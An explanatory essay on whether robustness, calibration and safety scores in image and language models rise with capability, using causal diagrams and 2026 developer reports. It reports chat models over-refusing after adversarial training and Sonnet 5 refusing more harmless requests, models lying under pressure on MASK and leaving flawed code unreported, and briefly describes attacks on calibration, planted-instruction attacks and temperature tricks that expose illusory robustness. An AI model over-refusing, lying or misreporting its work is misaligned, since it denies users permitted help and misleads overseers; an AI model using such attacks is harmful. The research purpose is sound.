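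The two findings about confidence are compatible. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a network's average confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose a standard network is right 95% of the time and assigns 98% confidence to every answer, while a robust one is right 85% of the time and assigns 60%. Overconfidence then falls from 98% to 60%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 3 points to 25. Lowering confidence in every answer always reduces overconfidence as defined here, whether or not it improves calibration.

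Temperature scaling tests how much of the change is only a shift in the general level of confidence. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The temperature is chosen on held-out data. Most of the robust networks that Croce and colleagues tested needed a temperature below 1, which raises confidence. On ordinary pictures, rescaling removed much of the calibration gap between robust and standard networks, but the robust ones remained somewhat worse. Networks trained against attacks with a limit on total change were sometimes better calibrated than the standard network before rescaling, but not after.

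None of these comparisons matched ordinary accuracy, and the pairs aren't fully matched in training either. Grabinski and colleagues trained all the standard partners with one recipe and no external data, even where the robust network had used some. Their standard version of WideResNet-70-16, one of the largest architectures, reached 87.91% accuracy, compared with 94.51% for a much smaller standard network and 91.10% for one of its own robust partners. Part of the difference in confidence may come from extra data or an unsuitable recipe.

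Recalibrating with a single temperature leaves the order of confidences largely unchanged, so it has little effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Standard networks were slightly better at this on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Grabinski and colleagues examined two pairs of networks, in which the AUROC was 0.90 for the standard network and 0.85 for the robust one in the first pair, and 0.93 and 0.88 in the second. Under a gradient-based attack, the standard networks' values fell to 0.09 and 0.28, while both robust networks reached 0.96. The value of 0.09 means that the standard network was usually more confident when wrong than when right. It probably rests on few correct answers, since such attacks leave a standard network almost none, but the robust networks' high values under attack are a real benefit.

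That benefit has limits. *LiST* (2026), which proposes a way of training robust and calibrated networks together, cites work on attacks that target a model's uncertainty and worsen its calibration without lowering its accuracy. A network that stays accurate under attack may therefore still become miscalibrated. Cresswell cites a related drawback for systems that express uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels. Adversarial training made these sets larger, and so less specific, even for unaltered inputs.

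### A link between inputs

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found what looks like stronger evidence for a link. For each dataset, they took one standard network, ranked the test pictures by the smallest change that flipped its answer, and split them into ten equal groups. The network was badly overconfident on the most easily attacked pictures and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest to attack. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the network was fairly well calibrated even on the pictures that were easiest to attack.

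This is a correlation across pictures within one model, and picture difficulty confounds it, as capability confounds comparisons across models. Accuracy rose steadily from the fragile groups to the robust ones, so the robust pictures are also the easy ones, on which a network has little room to be overconfident. The result therefore doesn't show that making a network more robust would calibrate it.

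Qin and colleagues used the pattern differently. They trained on unaltered pictures but softened the labels of fragile ones, for example by labeling a picture as 90% likely to be a cat instead of 100%. On CIFAR-100, calibration error fell from 6.1% to 2.3%, compared with 4.3% for temperature scaling, while accuracy stayed at about 79%. Under artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 16.7% to 6.4%. Size and accuracy are both matched here, so neither explains the calibration gain, but the method doesn't aim to make the network harder to attack.

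They also tested a form of adversarial training that teaches the same architecture to have low confidence on altered pictures. Its calibration error was about the same as the standard network's on CIFAR-10 (2.4% versus 2.5%) and higher on CIFAR-100 (8.0% versus 6.1%). Using information about which pictures are fragile helped calibration much more than training on attacked pictures did.

### New conditions, unfamiliar objects and private data

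Robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary distribution shifts. Croce and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted images, a later sample of CIFAR-10's categories and images from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy did better on all three, but they often had higher ordinary accuracy too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The clearest gain over standard networks was on corruptions such as noise and blur. Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy and found that adversarially trained networks did better on video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, though their raw accuracy was lower.

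In Grabinski and colleagues' tests, robust networks were less confident on every corruption, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well when the corruption changed the colours, as fog, brightness and contrast do. Adversarial training might also make networks more vulnerable to misleading background clues, such as the grass behind a cow. Such a clue is a large, smooth signal that tiny pixel changes can't erase, so adversarial training doesn't discourage its use, and a network that has lost its fragile features might rely on it more.

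Results on unfamiliar objects are similarly mixed. A good classifier should have low confidence on objects outside its categories. Croce and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit on image changes were worse at this than standard networks, while those trained with a limit on total change were about as good.

Findings on privacy and fairness also depend on which networks are compared. Cresswell cites a study in which all six adversarial defences tested made it easier to guess whether a given example was in the training data. Across a larger set of robust networks, Croce and colleagues found that some leaked less than a standard network, and that leakage correlated much more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than with robustness. Training methods that narrow this gap, such as early stopping, should therefore lower leakage without reducing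 robustness. Cresswell also reports that adversarial training widens differences in accuracy between classes, while Croce and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had smaller relative differences between classes under attack. These fairness results are compatible because the first compares robust with standard training and the second compares robust networks with each other.

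### Size, data and compute

Robustness grows with scale, but only with adversarial training. The standard networks in Grabinski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 list range from an 18-layer network to one with 70 layers and far more parameters, yet all of them had 0.0% accuracy under the leaderboard's attacks. The ImageNet classifiers, which Grabinski and colleagues tested with a gradient-based attack limited to 4/255, show the effect of scale under adversarial training.

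| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.13% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, one-step attacks | 53.83% | 29.43% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, multistep attacks | 62.41% | 35.47% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, Salman and colleagues' version | 52.50% | 31.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, Salman and colleagues' version | 63.87% | 42.23% |
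| WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial, Salman and colleagues' version | 68.41% | 44.75% |

Going from the smallest to the largest network trained by Salman and colleagues raises robust accuracy by 12.8 points. Going from the weakest to the strongest adversarial training recipe, with the architecture fixed at ResNet-50, raises it by the same amount. A researcher who compared the weak recipe on a small network with the strong recipe on a large one would credit the recipe with gains that came partly from size.

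Much of the gain from size also comes from higher ordinary accuracy. Under attack, the robust ResNet-50 trained with Salman and colleagues' method kept 66% of its correct answers and the wider network kept 65%, but the wider network had more correct answers to begin with.

The table also shows how studies can disagree about whether robustness and accuracy conflict. Ordinary and robust accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.9 among the five adversarially trained networks, but adding the one standard network reduces it to 0.09. Larger models and better training recipes raise both scores. Stronger training attacks, which Tsipras and colleagues tested at a fixed model size, raise robust accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy. The correlation therefore depends on which of these factors varies most among the models.

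Training data can matter more than network size. Two of the robust CIFAR-10 networks share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one trained with extra images had 65.88% accuracy under attack and 91.10% ordinary accuracy, compared with 57.20% and 85.29% for the one trained without them. A wider network of about half the depth, also trained without extra images, reached 56.86% under attack, only a third of a point less than the deeper network.

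Compute is harder to hold constant than model size. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network before the one that updates the weights, so each training step takes about eleven times as much compute as usual. Two networks of the same size may therefore have been trained with very different amounts of compute. Salman and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their widest networks at as many robustness levels as the others.

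Separating these influences requires training models of several sizes, each with and without adversarial training, on the same data and with a recorded amount of compute. The difference in robust accuracy within each size is the effect of adversarial training, the difference between sizes without it is the effect of scale, and any change in the first difference from one size to the next is the interaction. On CIFAR-10, scale alone left robust accuracy at zero, so nearly all of scale's effect comes from the interaction.

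### What carries over to language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel colours can, so adversarial training works differently for text. Developers can search for rewordings or added text that make a model fail and then train on those prompts, but this is slow because the search has to try many candidates. They can instead alter the numbers inside the model that represent the prompt, which can be adjusted smoothly using gradients. Latent adversarial training does this in the model's inner layers. It takes less compute, but a change inside the model may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

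*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that calibration can distort the robustness scores of adversarially trained text classifiers. It took models that seemed to resist attacks and rescaled their confidence with a temperature before attacking them. This significantly reduced the robustness of the extremely overconfident models.

The likely mechanism is that extreme confidence hides the attacker's progress. Suppose a classifier's raw score for the right label exceeds its score for the wrong label by 40. Its stated probability is so close to 1 that a computer working at the usual precision rounds it to exactly 1. If a reworded prompt cuts the lead to 35, the probability still rounds to 1, so the attacker sees no improvement and gives up. Dividing the scores by 20 leaves the model's answers unchanged but turns these leads into 2 and 1.75, and the probabilities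 into 88% and 85%, a difference the search can follow. Some adversarial training methods produce such confidence as a by-product, so a study that measured only the apparent robustness would report a trade-off between robustness and calibration when the training had mainly damaged calibration.

The illusory robustness of underconfident models was harder to expose, because the same standard calibration step wasn't enough and the temperature had to be optimized specifically for the attack. Researchers who want to know whether robustness and calibration are linked in a language model should therefore attack it at several temperatures and report the lowest accuracy they find.

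*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for guard models, which are language models that screen requests and replies for harmful content. It trained several families of guard model to be robust to rewording that preserves meaning, a milder goal than withstanding an attacker. The training didn't target calibration, but the trained models were calibrated about as well as, or better than, untrained ones with temperature scaling, and their accuracy stayed level or improved. Scale can't explain this result because the comparison holds the base model fixed.

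The comparison leaves the source of the gain uncertain, because the original models were mostly overconfident. Training that makes a model less confident will improve the calibration of an overconfident model and worsen that of a well-calibrated one, which would explain why robustness training helped these guard models and harmed the image classifiers that Croce and colleagues tested. Rescaling the original models' outputs with a single temperature improved their calibration by about as much. The robust models were not temperature-scaled, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would keep any advantage if both versions were recalibrated. A comparison that also matched accuracy would be useful, since the robust versions were sometimes more accurate.

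Adversarial training can also make chat models over-refuse. A small change to an image leaves its correct label the same, but in a chat the attacker disguises a harmful request and the training target is a refusal, so the model could lower its loss by refusing anything that looks disguised. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that refusals already spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and adversarial training deliberately produces prompts closest to the border between the two. Robustness would then appear to conflict with helpfulness, though much of the conflict would come from the training data.

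A matched control could test whether the choice of training examples causes the conflict between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Researchers would train one copy of the model to refuse disguised harmful requests and to answer harmless requests in the same disguises. They would train a second copy only on the refusals. Both copies should have the same size, the same number of training steps and similar capability scores after training. If jailbreak resistance improved equally in both but over-refusal rose only in the second copy, the conflict would come from the choice of examples.

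The image results also suggest that scale may be enough to protect language models against typos and paraphrases, on which Ren and colleagues' more capable models did better, but not against an attacker who keeps adapting to the model. If so, adding parameters without adversarial training would leave jailbreak resistance low, and the same adversarial training would bring larger gains in larger models. Testing only one size would miss this difference in gains, and testing only finished models from different companies would mix both effects with differences in the companies' safety budgets.

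## Common cause or mediator, and what follows for research priorities

An experiment on one base model can show whether truthfulness training also makes the model more robust. Most claims of synergy rest instead on the scores of finished models, so analysts must decide whether to adjust for capability. The right choice depends on whether capability is a common cause of both properties or a mediator between them, and the same scores can fit either.

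### Two diagrams that fit the same scores

If capability is a common cause, it affects both truthfulness and robustness, so a causal diagram has an arrow from capability to each. For example, training the same kind of model on ten times as much text may raise scores on both, even if nobody worked on either property.

If capability is a mediator, truthfulness affects capability, which in turn affects robustness. Suppose a company trains a model to check each step of its reasoning before answering, to make it more truthful. The training also improves the model's reading comprehension, which helps it handle altered text. The truthfulness work has then made the model more robust by making it more capable.

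Suppose every arrow has a strength of 0.8, so that raising a cause by one standard deviation raises its effect by 0.8.

| Quantity | Capability is a common cause | Capability is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of truthfulness with capability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of robustness with capability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of truthfulness with robustness | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Partial correlation after adjusting for capability | 0 | 0 |
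| Change in robustness when a developer raises truthfulness by 1 | 0 | +0.64 |
| Change in truthfulness when scaling raises capability by 1 | +0.80 | 0 |

Both diagrams imply the same correlations, so we could not tell them apart by studying finished models, however many we had. The partial correlation of zero is correct if capability is a common cause, but if capability is a mediator, adjusting for it removes a real effect of 0.64. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, therefore class a common cause as a good control and a mediator as a bad one.

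*Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) gives the example of teacher training, which improves how teachers interact with children and so helps the children develop. Among teachers who interact equally well, training no longer predicts the children's development, even though the training worked. An analyst can't detect this problem from statistical output. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) explains that leaving out a confounder and leaving out a mediator both change a regression coefficient, so a change in the coefficient is not a reason to include a variable.

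Both diagrams may well apply to real models. A strong base model may learn more from truthfulness training, and the training may then change its capability. In that case an analyst should adjust for capability measured before the training, not after it.

The common cause can also be the training recipe. Preference training may make a model more useful, which raises its capability score because it follows test instructions better, and may separately make it more truthful. Usefulness and truthfulness then correlate though neither affects the other. Comparing only models with similar post-training removes this influence more directly than adjusting for capability does. (Whether preference training does improve truthfulness depends on the data, since it lowered TruthfulQA scores in the older models of *More RLHF, More Trust?*.)

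### How selection can create a trade-off

A collider is a common effect of two causes. Adjusting for a collider, or studying only cases with a certain value of it, can create a correlation between the causes even if they are unrelated. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough for hospital admission. Among hospital patients, those who have one disease are less likely to have the other.

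Release decisions can also create or hide a correlation between capability and safety. Suppose the two are unrelated among all the models that companies train, and companies release a model if the sum of its two standardized scores is above average. A released model that is weak on one must be strong on the other, so the correlation among released models is −0.47. If companies release only the best fifth, it is −0.64. If the correlation among all trained models is instead +0.4, the above-average rule reduces it to −0.08 among released models.

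This false trade-off appears only if companies let strength on one score make up for weakness on the other. If they instead set a separate minimum for each, two unrelated scores stay unrelated among released models. Outsiders rarely know which kind of rule a company uses, and they don't see the models it rejected.

Companies may also hold back their strongest models. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's risk report also describes it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released. A study of publicly available models would have missed this model, which is near the top in both capability and safety, and so would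 have found a weaker correlation between the two.

### Evidence that separates the diagrams

The last two rows of the table suggest the experiments to run. A researcher could take the following steps to test whether truthfulness training works through capability.

1. Assign copies of one base model at random to truthfulness training or to similar training without the truthfulness content.
2. Measure capability and robustness in every copy. If robustness rises and capability doesn't, the effect doesn't run through capability.
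3. If both rise, give further copies enough general training to raise capability by the same amount, and measure their robustness.

Suppose truthfulness training adds 4 points of capability and 3 points of robustness. If general training that adds 4 points of capability also adds 3 points of robustness, capability can account for the whole robustness gain. If general training adds only 1 point of robustness, the other 2 points came from something other than capability. This assumes that both kinds of training improve the same capabilities, which may not be true even when the capability scores match.

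The experiment on scale needs models whose developers did little work on truthfulness, and base models come close to meeting this requirement. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 0.697, compared with 0.812 among chat models. That is hard to explain unless greater capability raises TruthfulQA scores. The correlation doesn't rule out that truthfulness also affects capability.

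The timing of the capability measurement also helps distinguish a confounder from a mediator. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a general rule against controlling for anything measured after the treatment. Capability measured before the safety work can be a confounder but not a mediator, while capability measured afterwards may be either. Leaderboards mostly test finished models, so nearly all their capability scores were measured after the safety work and could be either.

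The timing rule isn't enough. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment can make an estimate worse. Suppose capability raises truthfulness by 0.8 but has no effect on refusal, and a developer's unmeasured care raises both truthfulness and refusal by 0.4. Truthfulness and refusal then correlate at 0.16 only because of the developer's care. Adjusting for capability raises the correlation to 0.27, because it removes variation in truthfulness unrelated to that care and leaves the confounded part.

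Adjusting for a mediator can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose truthfulness training raises capability by 0.6 and does nothing for robustness, while better pretraining data raises both capability and robustness by 0.6. Among equally capable models, those with more truthfulness training will tend to have had worse data. The partial correlation between truthfulness training and robustness is therefore −0.29, which could be mistaken for a trade-off.

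Binkyte and colleagues conclude that observational data alone usually can't separate stable mechanisms from spurious dependence. They also say that a real synergy would appear in a diagram as two objectives sharing a pathway, so that one intervention on it serves both.

### Credit only for gains beyond capability

Ren and colleagues proposed a research policy that can be followed before the causal questions are settled. They want researchers to report how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability and to design benchmarks that correlate less with it. They also want developers to claim improved safety only when there is differential progress, meaning that safety improved disproportionately compared with the model's other attributes.

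The policy addresses incentives as much as statistics. Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work comes to count as safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want good publicity, and applicants fit their projects to what funders of safety research want.

Their argument about priorities borrows Rich Sutton's observation in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods able to use growing computing power tend to overtake clever ones that can't. If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise with capability, larger models will probably improve on that property anyway, and safety researchers should work instead on problems that will persist. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, adds that the share of computing power left for safety may be small once AI systems do much of the research,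 and that researchers shouldn't spend it on goals roughly equivalent to making models smarter.

Safetywashing (Ren et al., 2024) uses measured correlations rather than verbal arguments, which can support either side. For instance, one can argue that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial attacks, or that it might, since optical illusions fool even very intelligent humans. In the paper's data, AdvGLUE scores rise with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks does not.

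According to the post, the ideal outcome is training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. This is compatible with the advice to build benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability. A weak correlation marks a problem that scaling doesn't solve, and a successful technique would turn it into one that scaling does solve. Once every developer uses a robustness method that works better in larger models, researchers can move to another problem.

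If truthfulness training makes a model more robust only by making it more capable, as in the mediator diagram, Ren and colleagues' rule doesn't count the gain in robustness, although the effect is real. A developer who wants to know what the training will do to a model needs the total effect, which includes this gain. A funder who expects capability to rise anyway needs the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the training with capability held fixed. In the table's example the direct effect is zero, so the funder would have paid for a gain in capability, along with whatever hazards that brings.

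### Objections and replies

In a comment on the post, the reader shash42 objected that the correlations describe past AI progress. More capable models came out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply, so release date could explain why the scores rise together. If developers removed hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the strong negative correlation for hazardous knowledge would weaken and could turn positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

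If a safety score rises with capability because every leading developer now trains for the property it measures, abandoning that training would break the correlation, so in that case the correlation is not a reason to give the work lower priority. Similarly, measles is rare in some countries because people there vaccinate, and a government that stopped vaccinating because the disease was rare would soon have outbreaks.

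One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and shouldn't be expected to hold for models with new safety techniques. The author would rather calculate them within one class of models, such as those trained with human feedback, or within one model family. They also conceded that the correlations had differed less between base and chat models than expected. On some benchmarks, that small difference supports the paper's argument. Sycophancy correlates with capability at −0.656 among base models and −0.668 among chat models, so safety work after pretraining can't be the main explanation for that correlation.

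Correlations can also change as models improve, as the post acknowledges. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and the post predicts that sycophancy will follow the same pattern. Desai and colleagues' broader findings did hold when they repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Groups of that size are large enough to confirm that safety benchmarks agree less with each other than capability benchmarks do, but too small to show much about any single pair of benchmarks.

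A high correlation could also mean that the benchmark fails to capture the property it is named after, a possibility the post mentions in a footnote. In that case scores will rise with scale while the problem remains, and researchers should build a better test instead of leaving the area. Ren and colleagues' argument depends on the benchmark being good, which their correlations can't establish.

Scalable oversight research studies how people can supervise systems that outperform them. Researchers in the area test their methods on GPQA and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Scores on these tests correlate with capability at 0.777 and 0.888 respectively, and Ren and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are repackaged capability work. The correlations show that higher scores are poor evidence of better oversight, but they don't show that the methods would fail to help a person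 catch a stronger system's mistakes, because neither test measures that.

Scale may also solve a problem too late. If models could do serious damage by lying at a capability score of 5 but became acceptably honest only at 8, every model between 5 and 8 would be dangerous, even if honesty correlated with capability at 0.95. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research could bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them, and that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring safety supports Ren and colleagues' call for better benchmarks, but the risk that defences arrive late counts against leaving correlated problems to scale. Before doing so, a researcher would need to know the capability at which a problem becomes harmful and the capability at which it goes away, and a correlation doesn't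 show either.

Another commenter on the post asked why the paper's method diagram mentions the slope of a benchmark against capability when the analysis uses correlations. If every model scores between 50% and 52%, and the scores rise in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1, but a new technique that added 20 points would still stand out. The author agreed that the variation in scores between models matters and said the paper could have been clearer about it. Benchmark reports should therefore give the range of scores along with the correlation.

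The most serious risk in asking for decorrelated benchmarks is that they may measure nothing important. A researcher who can publish only with a low correlation to capability can get one by writing a noisy or irrelevant test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls safety benchmarks a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because their makers turn an abstract idea into prompts and then turn the replies into numbers. It found that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed (68%) use single exchanges with a model, which may miss what happens over a long conversation.

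Statistical checks would catch some bad tests, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can also give consistent scores while leaving out much of what it should cover. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests that a test's response to a meaningful intervention can be useful evidence even if the test is limited. For example, the maker of an honesty benchmark could train a model to lie in realistic situations outside the benchmark and check that its score falls. If it does, a low correlation between the benchmark and capability would be much more informative.

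### Why risk can grow while safety scores improve

As a model becomes more capable, it can become both more truthful and more useful to someone planning an attack. Ren and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that greater capability makes AI systems safer overall. A safety score usually measures how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tests, but risk also depends on what the model can do and what people let it do.

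Suppose a new model misbehaves in one task out of 5,000, while its predecessor did in one out of 1,000. Users trust the new model with ten times as many tasks, and its wider access makes each failure three times as damaging. Expected harm is then 1/5 × 10 × 3 = 6 times as high, even though the model's safety score has improved.

Anthropic made this kind of argument about Claude Mythos Preview. Its risk report notes that the model is more capable than any predecessor, that people use it with more autonomy, and that its skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. The system card, a published document describing the model's tests and risks, calls it both the best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*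 quotes the card's comparison with mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice if the experienced guide leads them up harder mountains.

### Turning differential progress into a number

Differential progress can be calculated in the same way as effective robustness, with the line fitted to older models. If the line is safety = 50 + 5 × capability, an older model with a capability of 2 scores 60. A new model with a capability of 4 scores 76, a gain of 16 points. The line predicts 70 for the new model, so scaling accounts for 10 points of the gain and differential progress for the other 6.

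Those 6 points don't show that the new model is safe enough. Suppose safe use requires a score of 40 + 10 × capability, because more capable models can do more damage. The old model met its requirement of 60, but the new one is 4 points below its requirement of 80, so the safety margin has shrunk despite the differential progress.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that separates safety progress from capability progress. Safety research extends the "safety range", roughly the capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other AI research advances the capability frontier. Development is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves less time at each capability level, so researchers make less safety progress before the next one arrives.

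*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the gap as capability minus control and points out that a growing gap is not necessarily large and does not prove that control is inadequate. The formula also assumes a fixed scale common to both quantities, but no such scale is available. A capability score from twelve exams and a refusal rate have different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless until someone decides how much refusal each level of capability requires. Making that decision requires a judgement about harm that no benchmark supplies.

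Researchers could also compare models of equal capability from different years. If a small 2026 model has the same capability score as the best model of 2024 but a higher safety score, something other than capability improved. This avoids extrapolating beyond the data. But small new models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so the comparison may attribute the larger model's influence to a safety technique.

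### Safety claims in 2026 developer reports

Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models often compare one model with the next. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but fell short of more capable recent models in its Opus and Mythos classes. It doesn't say there how much of the improvement greater capability would have produced. If its more capable models tend to be better aligned, that share may be considerable. Anthropic also reports that in cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

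Claude Opus 4.8 is a more informative case because its safety properties moved in opposite directions. According to Anthropic, it was better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures and much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. It was also somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, such as when attackers planted instructions in what it read. Capability alone is unlikely to have caused both changes. Anthropic says safeguards around the model close the gap in practice, but the model itself remains easier to attack.

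Alignment doesn't rise with every release either. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5's alignment about level with Opus 4.8's and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview's, although Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of planted instructions. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), apparently a press article reposted on a blog, reports a similar pattern on MASK, a test of lying under pressure.

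| Model | MASK honesty rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% |

On 1,500 examples, chance could explain the difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but not the five-point fall from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. In the MASK paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73.4% of examples. If Anthropic scored the test the same way, these Opus models were much more honest than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the paper had found that models trained with more compute lied more often. That correlation, from early 2025, would have been a poor guide to how Anthropic's next models would behave.

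Anthropic comes closest to a capability baseline in its assessments of overall risk. Its report on Opus 4.8, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, rates alignment risk as "very low, but higher than" it was for models before Mythos Preview. Thezvi attributes this to alignment techniques improving more slowly than capabilities. Anthropic's rating weighs better behaviour against greater capability, but it is a judgement by the company that sells the models, and outsiders can't recalculate it.

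A developer could publish a comparison that outsiders can check. For example, it might report that its new model resists 92% of attacks, that its predecessor resisted 85%, and that a line fitted to earlier models predicts 88% at the new model's capability. Readers could then attribute 4 points of the 7-point improvement to something other than capability, and could dispute the fitted line.
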